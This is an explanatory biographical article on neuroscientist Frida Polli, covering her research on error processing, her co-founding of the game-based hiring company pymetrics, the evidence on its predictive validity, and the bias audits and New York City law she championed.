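# Frida Polli: from neuroscience research to co-founding pymetrics

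## What did Frida Polli study before she went into business?

Before she went to business school, Frida Polli worked for about a decade in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities such as attention and self-control. She mostly studied what happens in the brain when people make mistakes. She later co-founded pymetrics, a company that used computer games and machine learning to match job applicants to jobs, and led it until its sale in 2022.

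Polli earned a BA from Dartmouth College and a PhD from Suffolk University in Boston. She did her doctoral research in a psychiatric brain-imaging group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. She probably received the doctorate in 2007 or 2008, since a federal fellowship for her doctoral training was due to run until August 2007 and a postdoctoral one began in September 2008. She then worked at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher with John Gabrieli, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences.

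Biographies of Polli tend to lead with the more famous universities. MIT News' *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes Frida Polli as visiting innovation scholar*, which announced her later return to MIT, does not mention Suffolk. *Frida Polli*, a short profile from the consulting firm BCG, lists all her degrees but introduces her as "Harvard- and MIT-trained". That phrase is accurate about where she learned to do research, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Harvard or MIT awarded her doctorate, and neither did. Her Harvard degree is an MBA, which she earned afterwards.

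The doctoral fellowship, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, started in August 2004. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $29,360 for its first year. Polli proposed to study failures of inhibition, when someone does the automatic thing instead of the thing they intended, first in healthy people and then in people with schizophrenia. She planned to combine functional MRI, which shows fairly well where brain activity occurs, with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the faint magnetic fields of nerve cells and shows very precisely when it occurs. Grantome links six papers from 2005 to 2009 to the fellowship, and Polli is the first author of four.

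### Eye movements in a scanner

In her doctoral research, Polli used a behavioural task called the antisaccade task. A behavioural task is a short, timed exercise that measures people's responses rather than relying on their descriptions of themselves, and the pymetrics games later used the same idea. A saccade is the quick jump the eyes make from one point to another. In the antisaccade task, the participant stares at a point in the middle of a screen, a target suddenly appears off to one side, and the participant has to look at the empty mirror-image spot on the other side. On easier comparison trials, called prosaccades, the participant just looks at the target.

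Looking at something that suddenly appears is close to a reflex, so the participant has to hold the reflex back and work out where to look instead. *Quantitative meta-analysis of fMRI and PET studies reveals consistent activation* (Jamadar, Fielding and Egan, 2013) describes one account in which the two eye movements race each other, and the reflex wins if the planned movement is not ready in time. The task appeals to researchers because even healthy people make errors, and an eye tracker shows clearly when they make them.

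Functional MRI measures nerve cell activity indirectly. When a brain region becomes more active, fresh blood flows to it, and the scanner detects the resulting change in oxygen. The signal peaks about five or six seconds after the event that triggered it, and it is weak, so researchers average it over many trials and many people. A region "activates" if its signal is higher than during a comparison condition, such as staring at a fixed point, and "deactivates" if its signal is lower.

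Polli's main interest was the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue on the inner face of each hemisphere, towards the front. She did her doctoral work in the laboratory of Dara Manoach, a psychiatry researcher at Massachusetts General. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Manoach and Agam, 2013) describes the usual division of the strip into two parts. The dorsal (upper) part works with regions that handle movement and deliberate thought. The rostral (front) part is closely linked to regions that handle emotion, including the amygdala. It also belongs to the default network, a set of regions that are active when a person's thoughts turn inward and normally become less active when the person concentrates on something difficult.

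### The 2005 paper on errors

Researchers already knew that both parts of the anterior cingulate become more active when people make errors, but they did not know what the activity was for. Some of it might be part of the lapse that caused the error, and some might be a reaction to the error. Polli and her co-authors tried to separate the two by their timing.

Their paper, *Rostral and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex make dissociable contributions during antisaccade error commission* (2005), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Eighteen healthy people did antisaccade and prosaccade trials in the scanner. The researchers estimated the signal at successive moments in the trial, using a model that estimates the shape of the rise and fall from the data instead of assuming a standard curve. They compared correct and wrong antisaccades with a baseline of staring at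 a fixed point, and then with each other.

Early in the trial, the rostral region in both hemispheres deactivated on correct responses but not on errors. Other parts of the default network showed the same pattern, but the difference between errors and correct responses was statistically significant only in the rostral cingulate. Later in the trial, activity in both the rostral and dorsal regions rose higher on errors than on correct responses. The authors concluded that accurate performance involves reducing activity in the rostral region and the rest of the default network, and suggested that both parts of the cingulate help to evaluate an error after it occurs.

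The participant's mind may have been elsewhere when the target appeared, which is roughly how Manoach and Agam interpret the result. This is plausible, but the experiment could not prove it. The scans place the failure to quieten early in the trial, which doesn't establish that it made the eyes go the wrong way. Something else, such as fatigue, might have caused both. The sample of eighteen people was also small, though ordinary for imaging work at the time.

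Later studies have supported the early half of the finding. Other researchers saw the same rostral pattern in children, adolescents and young adults, and Manoach and Agam cite two further studies in which the default network was already more active on the trial before an error. Manoach's laboratory then tracked the activity across five trials, from two before an error to two after it, in *Network Dynamics Underlying Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs in Response to Errors* (2013), and found a cycle. As default-network activity rose, people responded faster and more riskily until they made a mistake. The activity then fell again and they slowed down.

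How the rostral and dorsal regions divide the later work of evaluation is less settled. Jamadar and colleagues pooled 18 imaging studies with 315 participants and found that the anterior cingulate was consistently more active on antisaccades than on prosaccades. That supports its involvement in the task. But it is a comparison between two kinds of trial, not between errors and correct responses, so it does not test Polli's result. (Their summary of the 2005 paper also credits only the rostral region with evaluating errors, where the paper itself credits both.)

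Studying people with brain damage is a more direct test, because it can show what they lose without a region. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with injuries to the rostral cingulate and tissue next to it. The fast electrical response that normally distinguishes errors from correct actions was impaired, but the patients could still report their errors aloud. The rostral region therefore seems to matter for the rapid reaction to a mistake, but people can still know they have made one when it is damaged.

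Some researchers doubt the broader division of the cingulate into a thinking part and a feeling part. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* (2013) describes mounting evidence against it. *Local and network-level dysregulation of error processing is associated with binge drinking* (2021) defends a version of it for errors, on the grounds that the rostral region responds more when a mistake comes with frustration or bodily arousal. Polli's 2005 result does not depend on which view is right, because it concerns when the two regions respond, not whether one is "emotional".

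### Schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia make more antisaccade errors than healthy people, possibly because they fail to register a mistake and adjust to it. On most timed tasks, people gradually speed up until they make an error, then slow down and become more accurate for a while. Patients who lacked that correction would make more errors.

In *Schizophrenia patients show intact immediate error-related performance adjustments on an antisaccade task*, Polli, Barton and colleagues (2006) examined how 21 patients and 14 healthy people adjusted to their errors. They measured changes in reaction time before, during and after errors, how each group traded speed against accuracy, and how often and in what way people corrected a wrong eye movement. The patients made more errors, and even their correct responses were slower, but they performed similarly to the healthy group on all the measures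 of adjustment.

With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference, so "intact" is a little strong. Manoach and Agam report that other laboratories have often found the same result, though some have found impaired adjustments. The 2006 paper ended by suggesting that some other part of error processing might be abnormal in a way that would appear in brain scans or electrical recordings but not in reaction times.

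Polli's next schizophrenia paper, published in *Brain* in 2008, examined that possibility with functional MRI. In patients, two brain circuits responded more weakly to errors. One joins the dorsal cingulate to the substantia nigra, caudate and putamen, deep structures that help people learn from the results of their actions. The other joins the rostral cingulate to the insula and amygdala, which help register how much a result matters. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for antipsychotic dose and the number of errors each person made. The second control is important because people who err often may find each error less surprising. Stronger dorsal cingulate responses were also associated with lower error rates.

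Together, the two papers suggest that patients can adjust from one trial to the next even though their brains react less to errors. Manoach and Agam proposed that the weaker reaction might hinder more gradual learning from mistakes and so contribute to the rigid, repetitive behaviour common in schizophrenia. In 2013 they called the evidence for weaker responses "remarkably consistent".

Results from Manoach's own laboratory are more mixed. *A Hypomethylating Variant of MTHFR, 677C>T, Blunts the Neural Response to Errors* (2011) found no difference in dorsal cingulate response between patients and healthy people, but carriers of a common gene variant had weaker responses whether or not they had schizophrenia. *Dissociable Genetic Contributions to Error Processing* (2014) again found no difference between diagnostic groups in the dorsal cingulate, although the electrical response to errors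 was smaller in schizophrenia. The electrical response can be smaller while the dorsal cingulate response is unchanged because the two seem to have different sources. When the laboratory combined MEG and electrical recording with functional MRI, much as Polli's fellowship application had proposed, it traced the electrical response to the posterior cingulate, further back in the brain.

Reduced activity during the task is not unique to schizophrenia either. *Evaluating the Specificity of Cognitive Control Deficits in Schizophrenia Using Antisaccades* (2018) included healthy people with poor cognitive control, who also showed reduced activity in parts of the frontal lobe and insula. The 2008 finding is best understood as a real difference in one group of patients that later studies, including some from the same laboratory, have only partly reproduced.

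Polli was also second author of a 2008 paper on autism, led by Katharine Thakkar, that used the same approach. In people with autism, the cingulate was overactive. It responded more strongly to errors and was also more active on trials they had got right. The higher the activity on correct trials, the more severe the repetitive behaviour that clinicians had recorded. Manoach and Agam suggest that an "error" signal after a correct response might push someone to repeat an action, though they describe the evidence on error processing in autism as preliminary.

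### Depression, and the move to MIT

At MIT, Polli began studying depression. Her second federal fellowship started in September 2008 and was due to run for two years, with $53,210 for the second year, according to Grantome. The proposal built on the central idea of the 2005 paper. If the default network has to quieten for people to perform well, rumination, or going over one's troubles again and again, might keep it active and interfere with what they are trying to do.

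Neurotree, a database of scientists' academic lineages, reproduces the application. Polli planned to recruit 30 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people. They would do the Eriksen flanker task, responding to a central symbol while ignoring distracting ones on either side. During the task, researchers would scan their brains with functional MRI, record electrical activity through 128 scalp sensors, and measure pupil size, a sign of arousal.

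She made four predictions. The default network would be more active in depressed people, especially those who ruminated more. On correct trials, higher activity in this network would go with lower activity in the "task-positive" network, which supports demanding mental work. Depressed people's brains and bodies would react more strongly to errors than those of healthy people. And arousal, which ought to sharpen concentration on the trial after an error, would help depressed people less.

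These were hypotheses, and there is no sign that Polli published a test of them. The only paper Grantome links to the fellowship, from 2012, is about how the brain's wiring predicts which patches of cortex respond to faces. While her fellowship was under way, WashU's *Brain functions differently in people with depression* (2009) reported a study from Washington University's medical school in which the default network stayed active in depressed people even while they concentrated on a task. That fits the part of her first prediction about depression, but the study didn't test her predictions about errors and arousal.

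MIT News credits Polli with more than 30 peer-reviewed articles and a Young Investigator Award from the Brain and Behavior Research Foundation, a charity that funds psychiatric research. It does not give the year of the award. Polli was already a student at Harvard Business School by 2010, when the depression fellowship was due to end.

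## How did she come to found pymetrics, and how did it work?

Polli left research because she wanted to put it to practical use. She told Hong in about 2019, in the student magazine Business Today's *An Interview with Frida Polli (Co-Founder and CEO of pymetrics)*, that she had liked the research but "wasn't excited about the lack of application". She gave a more personal reason in *A Netflix for Your Career?*, an article for the Forté Foundation, a nonprofit that supports women in business. She wrote that she loved brain science but academic life did not suit her.

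Polli majored in English at Dartmouth, discovered neuroscience in her last year there, and then spent two years on pre-medical courses before deciding against medicine. Her science colleagues advised her against an MBA because they thought it would teach her nothing. She went to Harvard Business School anyway, hoping to start a company but not knowing what kind. She held a Robert Kaplan Life Science Fellowship there and graduated in 2012.

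At Harvard she watched her classmates look for jobs, which she says business students spend much of their two years doing. In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, covered by The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Pymetrics facilitates job search through games*, 2014), she said the problem she saw was that recruiting was inefficient and missed good candidates. In her Forté article she instead emphasised that students didn't know which career to choose.

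She also took several common career questionnaires, including the Myers-Briggs personality test, and thought little of them. Matthew Malter Cohen, then head of product at pymetrics, explained why to Kosinski in *You Should be a Project Manager*, an early review of the product. He said that questionnaires can only show people what they already believe about themselves, and that applicants who can guess what a bank wants to hear can say it. Polli had spent a decade using behavioural tasks, which measure what people do, and these seemed to avoid both problems.

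### The MIT competition

While at business school, Polli was also part of a biotechnology venture, Aukera Therapeutics. Its founders hoped to use a protein called angiogenin to treat ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. In 2010 Aukera won the life sciences track of the MIT $100K Entrepreneurship Competition, a business plan contest, along with an Audience Choice Award and $30,000.

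Some biographies shorten this. MIT's Work of the Future task force lists Polli as "an MIT 100K winner", which could suggest that she won the whole competition. MIT News credits her with the track prize "as a member of" Aukera. Her role in the team is unclear. BioSpace's copy of the announcement, *Aukera Therapeutics Named 2010 MIT Business Plan Contest Life Sciences Track Winner*, quotes Meridith Unger as chief executive and does not mention Polli.

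### Julie Yoo and the founding date

Polli co-founded pymetrics with Julie Yoo, whom she met when both were postdoctoral researchers at MIT. Yoo had the engineering background that Polli lacked. *Unique engineering education leads to HR startup pymetrics*, Stauffer's 2015 profile for the University of Waterloo, lists a first degree in computer engineering and a master's in electrical engineering, both from Waterloo, and a joint Harvard/MIT PhD in which she studied neuroscience. Yoo had also worked on machine learning at MIT and the US Department of Defense. She was chief technology officer when the product launched and later chief scientific officer, while Polli was chief executive throughout.

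Yoo probably left in 2017, but the only source for that year is Mesh's *Julie Yoo*, a profile that software compiled from the web. She was still chief scientific officer in February 2017, when she gave the interview in SiliconANGLE's *Pymetrics uses neuroscience games and big data to get people hired* (2017). Polli's later biographies tend to leave Yoo out. The one Polli supplied to the Milken Institute, a think tank, calls her the "founder" of pymetrics, not a co-founder.

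Sources disagree about when the company began. Stauffer, MIT News and pymetrics' own press release for its launch in December 2013 all give 2012. The investor page BBG Ventures' *Pymetrics* gives September 2013, and Zarya (2016), in *This Female-Led Startup Says It Knows How to Take the Bias Out*, called it a "three-year-old company" in August 2016, which also implies 2013. Another investor page, Workday Ventures' *pymetrics*, gives 2011. Polli and Yoo most likely started the company in 2012 and opened the product to the public at the end of 2013. The press release is also the earliest of these sources, written soon enough after the founding that a misremembered date is less likely.

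### The games

The first version of pymetrics was for students, who played 12 short games on a website and received a sentence about themselves after each one. At the end they got a report on their strengths and weaknesses and a list of the industries that suited them best. They could then let pymetrics pass their details to recruiters. Recruiters saw only the students who were a good fit, so a poor match did not harm the student.

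Polli and Yoo adapted most of the games from laboratory tasks. In the go/no-go game, as Stauffer describes it, the player presses the space bar when a red circle appears and does nothing when the circle is green. The game records how quickly and accurately the player responds. Someone who presses at a green circle has failed to hold back a response, like a participant in Polli's antisaccade experiments who glanced at the target. Someone who makes few such mistakes but responds slowly is trading speed for accuracy. Pymetrics estimated traits such as impulsiveness and attention from many rounds of the game.

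Other games worked in the same indirect way. Players pumped up a balloon that might burst, divided money with a stranger, memorised strings of numbers, or judged someone's emotion from a photograph of the eyes. Kosinski always split the money evenly and was told that "using a situation to pursue your interests can be a real strength". After the emotion game, he was surprised to be told that other people's feelings did not affect him. His third-best career match was education, a field he had already tried and disliked.

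Each game produced several measurements, so a dozen games could yield a long list of traits. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported 49 in 2014, and a later student post on a Harvard Business School site reported 90, still from 12 games in under half an hour. With so little playing time, some of those 90 scores must rest on very few responses. That matters more in hiring than in a laboratory, where researchers can average over many people and an error about any one of them does little harm.

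### Matching applicants to jobs

By 2016 pymetrics was selling mainly to employers. It helped them sort applicants, find staff who might suit another role, and search more widely for candidates. Applicants now played the games because an employer had sent them, and a poor match could end their application.

The best account of how pymetrics worked is an outside study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications that the company scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no veto over the results.

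An employer first chose at least 50 people who already did the job. They played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to tell their results apart from those of random people in its database. Applicants then played 12 or 16 games, and the model gave each a score between 0 and 1 for how closely they resembled the employees. Applicants above the standard cut-off of 0.5 got a "recommend" and those below it a "do not recommend", although some employers preferred three or five bands. On average the models recommended 58 per cent of the applicants for a position. pymetrics also tested for differences between demographic groups and adjusted its models.

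The employer made the final decision, but the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection in practice, though they acknowledge that they could not see what hiring managers did with the results.

pymetrics and its investors often said that the models learned from a company's top performers. But a model that compares employees with random people learns what sets those employees apart from the public, which is not necessarily what makes them good at the job. If everyone in an accounts department, good or bad, is careful with detail, the model will favour careful applicants whether or not care separates the best accountants from the worst. To learn whether it does, the model would need results from weaker employees in the same job.

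### Did it pigeonhole people?

Polli said that no result was good or bad in itself, telling Hong that "either end of the spectrum could be positive", depending on the role. Close attention to detail helps in some jobs and gets in the way in others. She contrasted this with college admissions tests, where anyone below a threshold loses the opportunity.

This describes the traits fairly but is less accurate about the hiring decision. Once pymetrics had built a model for a job, some results were better than others for that job, and there was a threshold. Polli had conceded this earlier in the interview, when she compared the games with reviewing résumés and said that an employer has to draw the line somewhere.

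Hong raised the objection that a student who scores as a risk-taker with a short attention span might change, or might want the job badly enough to do it well. Polli replied that people would typically play again about once a year, so the games would pick up changes. The result was also a probability, which employers were supposed to weigh with other information. She added that a poor match didn't rule out a whole career, because "every algorithm for every job is different", and someone who was wrong for marketing at one company might be right for it at another.

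The data partly support her last answer. Bommasani and colleagues took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 models. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the games did not sort people into generally employable and unemployable groups.

But the models were less distinct than Polli suggested. The 1,746 positions in the data shared 555 models, 42 of which served more than one employer. Different models also tended to produce similar results for the same person, partly because they all used one set of game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. About 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce. Few people would apply widely enough to find the models that would recommend them, since most applied to only one position.

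A related worry is that a model trained on current employees will pick more people like them. Polli replied that the people it picked would resemble those employees in how they think, not in who they are. She told Zarya that as many women as men fitted the profile for finance careers. In June 2018 she told Zipkin, in *This Single Mom Turned Tech Entrepreneur Shares How She Rose Above Self-Doubt*, that employers who stopped relying on résumés could recruit from 2,500 American colleges instead of their usual eight. If these figures are accurate, they address the concern about background but not the one about ways of thinking. A bank full of risk-takers that trains a model on its own staff will get more risk-takers, and it may never learn whether cautious people would have done better.

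### Did the games predict who would do well?

In her profile of Yoo, Stauffer reports that in early trials with MBA students, adding pymetrics recommendations to the hiring process raised the share of interns who became full-time employees from 75 to 91 per cent. She gives no source, though the number presumably came from the company. She also does not name the employer or say how many interns took part, whether the two groups were comparable, or who ran the trials.

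With 20 interns in each group, the difference would be about three people, which could easily be luck. With several hundred in each, it would be hard to dismiss as luck, but there would still be other explanations, such as a better year for hiring. Conversion is also only a rough guide to performance, since it depends on whether the company has a vacancy and whether the intern wants the job.

In its 2013 launch release, pymetrics said that students who scored highly for a company or industry were five to seven times more likely to get an interview, and that top candidates were over three times more likely than the average student to get an offer. If recruiters in these pilots could see the recommendations, as they were meant to, the figures may show only that recruiters followed them.

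Pymetrics later published case studies on job performance. *Pymetrics B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* lists a 7 per cent performance increase at one employer and better performance among more than 600 call-centre hires at another. This evidence is more relevant, but pymetrics selected and reported it itself, and most of the clients are anonymous. HCM Technology Report relays results for the hiring process at Unilever, the consumer goods company, where applications doubled and the average hiring time fell from four months to four weeks. Unilever had introduced video interviews from another vendor, HireVue, at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the games alone.

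There is very little independent evidence on whether pymetrics identifies good employees. For a 2015 NPR report, *Recruiting Better Talent With Brain Games And Big Data*, Noguchi asked Frederick Morgeson, an organisational psychologist at Michigan State University, about pymetrics and similar companies. He said some tests do predict job performance, but only research could show whether these tests measured what their makers claimed. Noguchi added that very little independent research existed. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues had millions of pymetrics scores but no record of how anyone performed at work, so they could not say whether the models picked good employees.

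Research on other hiring games is also inconclusive. Fornari, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Problem-Solving in HR Contexts*, gave 78 people a five-minute problem-solving game and an established questionnaire on the same skill, and found no significant agreement between the two. Polli would probably have expected this, since she thought people were poor judges of themselves, but the result does not show that the game measured the skill correctly.

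A convincing test would score applicants, hire people with both high and low scores, and compare their work a year or two later. There seems to be no published independent study of this kind for pymetrics. The games may well have predicted performance in some jobs, but the public evidence for this comes almost entirely from the company.

### Growth under Polli

Employers still bought the product. According to Harvard Business School's *Pymetrics* (2015), a student's post that draws on an article in Inc. magazine, the company funded itself from revenue until December 2013. It then raised $2.5 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Zarya reported a further $6.13 million in August 2016, from Khosla, BBG Ventures and others. Jazz Venture Partners led an $8 million round in September 2017. GamesBeat's *Pymetrics raises $8 million for job-matching with AI and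 neuroscience games* also lists the investment arms of the software company Workday and the staffing company Randstad among the investors.

The largest round, $40 million, came in September 2018. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, gives the total raised as $56.8 million, which is close to the sum of the four rounds. Polli's Milken Institute biography gives about $90 million. That figure comes only from her and may include money the company raised after 2018.

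Some of the investors were also customers or partners. The consulting firm Mercer invested in pymetrics, used it, and sold a version to its own clients as Mercer Match. Zarya's article quoted a Mercer partner who praised the games by comparing them to a blind audition, and it made clear that Mercer had a stake in the company.

The company had ten employees in 2015, 20 in August 2016 and 78 in June 2018. By then it had more than 60 corporate clients, including Unilever, Accenture, LinkedIn and Tesla, and over a million people had played the games. Polli opened offices in London and Singapore and later in Australia, mostly following the multinationals that were interested in buying. Her Milken biography also lists JP Morgan Chase, Blackstone and BCG as clients and gives the total as 150 companies. That number is credible, since Bommasani and colleagues counted 156 employers and 3.4 million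 applicants in their data. Polli hired Bob Toohey, formerly head of personnel at Verizon, as president to run the company's operations.

Polli holds several patents on the technology. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated hiring in the UK, examined one of the company's US patents and found that it included detailed statistical comparisons of how different groups of workers and candidates had scored. The World Economic Forum, Forbes and Inc. listed pymetrics among promising or fast-growing companies in 2018 and 2019.

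## How did she argue that hiring algorithms should be audited?

Polli accepted that hiring algorithms, which score or rank job applicants using data about them, could be biased. But she argued that human recruiters are biased too, and that bias is easier to find and remove in software.

In a chapter on fair hiring technology, Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook wrote that traditional hiring is "plagued with bias" and does not work for women or for racial and ethnic minorities. In Harvard Business Review's *Using AI to Eliminate Bias from Hiring*, Polli added that recruiters lack the time to consider every applicant, so they use biased methods to narrow the pool, whereas software can assess everyone. She argued that when AI is biased, the deepest cause is the human behaviour it imitates.

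She also thought it was too late to keep algorithms out of hiring, and told Hong that "we're kidding ourselves" if we don't think they already dominate recruiting. LinkedIn and Indeed use them to choose which jobs and candidates to show, and many employers search résumés for keywords. She complained that most of these tools look for the same type of person. Vanian (2021) reported in *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning* that little was then known about how many employers used AI hiring tools, but Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told him that practically every job seeker would face one at some point.

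The case for using more algorithms in hiring depends on Polli's third claim, that a company can test an algorithm and correct it, because neither of the earlier points shows that employers should use more of them. "There are ways to audit out biased algorithms," she told Hong. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an audit to the safety tests on a new car. If the technology fails, its maker has to fix it before anyone uses it.

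An advantage of algorithms over recruiters is that a company can test and correct them before they affect any applicants. It can run a model on thousands of people, compare the results for men and women, change the model and run it again. But in *As Algorithms Battle Biases* (Ray, 2019), Marlon Twyman, a communications researcher at the University of Southern California, said he didn't see how technology exposed to biased humans could do much better than they do. Testing addresses his objection only for the kinds of bias that the test measures.

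### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

US law recognises two kinds of hiring discrimination. One is treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. The other is adverse impact, also called disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral selection procedure passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Leaving race and sex out of a model does not prevent adverse impact, because the other data it uses may differ between groups.

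Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule, for what counts as "substantially lower". If the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's is below 0.8, that suggests adverse impact. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 35 women pass, the ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70, so the procedure fails. If 42 women pass instead, the ratio is 0.84 and the procedure passes.

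The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is only 0.60, but the difference is two people and could easily be luck. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.84, but the gap is far too large to be luck. Careful testers therefore also check statistical significance.

A procedure that fails can still be legal if the employer shows that it serves a necessary business purpose, according to Brookings, a think tank. But the employer loses if the person suing can identify another procedure that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

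Polli told Ray that the rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. Ray gives no figures for the second claim. He also interviewed Manish Raghavan, a Cornell computer scientist who had studied pymetrics and other vendors. Raghavan pointed out that a tool could satisfy the rule by choosing the best men and a random sample of women. The women would then tend to do worse in the job than the men, which might confirm the stereotypes the rule was supposed to counter. A tool that picked all candidates at random would normally pass too.

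### How pymetrics tested its models

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 conference paper that Polli co-wrote with Wilson, Ghosh and others, gives the fullest account of the company's testing. After training a model on the game results of a client's employees, pymetrics tested it on a separate "bias group". This usually contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, with each demographic group equally represented. The data scientist searched for the combination of game measurements that gave the best predictions with the least bias.

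At the time, pymetrics typically sorted applicants into three bands, with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and checked the four-fifths ratio at both. It did not release a model that failed. If no model was both accurate and fair enough, staff could go back to the client and reconsider which employees to train the model on. The company said it also kept testing models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

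These tests were necessary because different groups got different results on the games. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* says the games were designed so that scores would not correlate with protected characteristics. But in the data Wilson and colleagues examined, men and women differed significantly on 19 or 30 of the 64 measurements, depending on the statistical test. Many of these differences may have been small, but a model could have combined them into a large one.

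In 2018 pymetrics released its testing code, audit-AI, for anyone to use. Priyanka Jain, a product lead, told InfoQ (2018) that the company had a responsibility to share it. The code compares a model's results across demographic groups. pymetrics' *audit-AI* page lists the four-fifths rule and several tests of statistical significance. The code can also compare pass rates at different cut-offs, since a model may be fair at one and unfair at another. The company's lead data scientist told VentureBeat that the code worked on the output of almost any machine-learning method, so a lender could use it to check a model that predicts loan repayment.

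Outsiders could now inspect the method but could not use it to check the company's own models, because pymetrics kept its model-building code and its players' data private.

### The Northeastern audit

In December 2019 Polli told Ray that pymetrics was close to hiring an outside auditor. The company signed a contract with Northeastern University in March 2020, and a team under the computer scientist Christo Wilson carried out the audit that summer. Wilson and colleagues think it may be the first publicly documented fairness audit of a willing company by outside investigators.

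The auditors received source code, internal manuals and eight "notebooks", the working documents in which pymetrics' data scientists built models. One was a blank template and seven came from real client projects. The auditors spent most of their time on the only project that came with its full data.

They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to the two sex and five ethnic categories that federal regulators use. The models did not take sex, ethnicity or obvious stand-ins such as postcodes as inputs. The team then imagined a dishonest client who supplies fake or one-sided data about its employees, but could not get a biased model past the checks. The software either found a fair model despite the bad data or flagged the failure.

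The protection against dishonest or careless staff was weaker. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

The auditors also looked at missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, so this could have hidden a bias. The auditors tried filling the gaps in several other ways, and the model still passed.

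The team was less sure about the bias group, which consisted of past players who had agreed to give their details and who might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. pymetrics supplied some reassuring figures of its own, but the team could not directly check whether the two groups were similar.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to limits that they set out at length. They had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or its demographic categories, and not to test combinations of categories. Without tests of combinations, a tool could pass even if it disadvantaged a group such as Black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women pass. The ratio of women to men is 0.85, and so is the ratio of Black to white applicants, so the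 tool passes both tests. But Black women pass at 0.70 times the rate of everyone else. According to the paper, pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations, but it might have faced a legal challenge if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators do not recognise.

The team also did not examine whether the games measured ability or predicted performance at work. Wilson told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge. pymetrics showed the auditors confidential results from its own validation studies, and the auditors urged the company to publish them. Polli told HR Brew that year that a validation study was under review for publication.

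Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that auditors should examine the assumptions behind a hiring tool as well as whether it works as intended. HireVue, the video-interview company, had hired one firm to examine bias and another to examine validity. These auditors examined more than Wilson's team did, but they worked from documents, interviews and trial runs, while Wilson's team had the code.

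### Was the audit independent?

pymetrics paid for the audit, and Polli and three of her employees are among the paper's eight authors. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, an organisation that offers a course in AI auditing. He told HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue were not audits but "a consulting gig". A real audit, in his view, needs independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback loop to the company.

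Wilson and colleagues had anticipated some of this. pymetrics paid the university the full grant before the team delivered its findings. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for nothing. The team did not tell pymetrics what tests it planned. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the team discussed it publicly, but it could not stop the team from publishing. They say that the pymetrics authors helped with the background, design and discussion of the paper but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

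In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has also published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the original report. The audit team wrote that report alone, so readers concerned about Polli's co-authorship can read it instead.

These are good safeguards, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the audit as an example of accountability done well. But they do not fully answer Carrier's objection, because pymetrics still chose the standard it was judged by. The audit is strong evidence that in summer 2020 the company's normal process did what pymetrics had promised about the four-fifths rule.

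### Local Law 144

pymetrics was by then active in policy as well. Polli told Hong in about 2019 that the company had hired a policy analyst because it was getting so much of this work. In 2020 the New York City Council took up a bill, Introduction 1894, to require bias audits of hiring tools. pymetrics lobbied for it, according to O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, an Associated Press report.

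Maurer (2020) reported in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* that the original bill would have made vendors provide audits before selling their tools. The final version made employers responsible for the audits. The council passed it by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 as Local Law 144.

Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten days in advance, according to the official bill summary quoted by CDIA, a trade association. The law does not set a score that the tool must reach to pass. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation.

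Civil liberties groups had objected from the start. In testimony to the council, NYCLU (2020), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the bill, arguing that it would "give cover to vendors" selling discriminatory systems. Cahn (2020), of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told the council that the bill fell far short of its goal and might have "dire unintended consequences".

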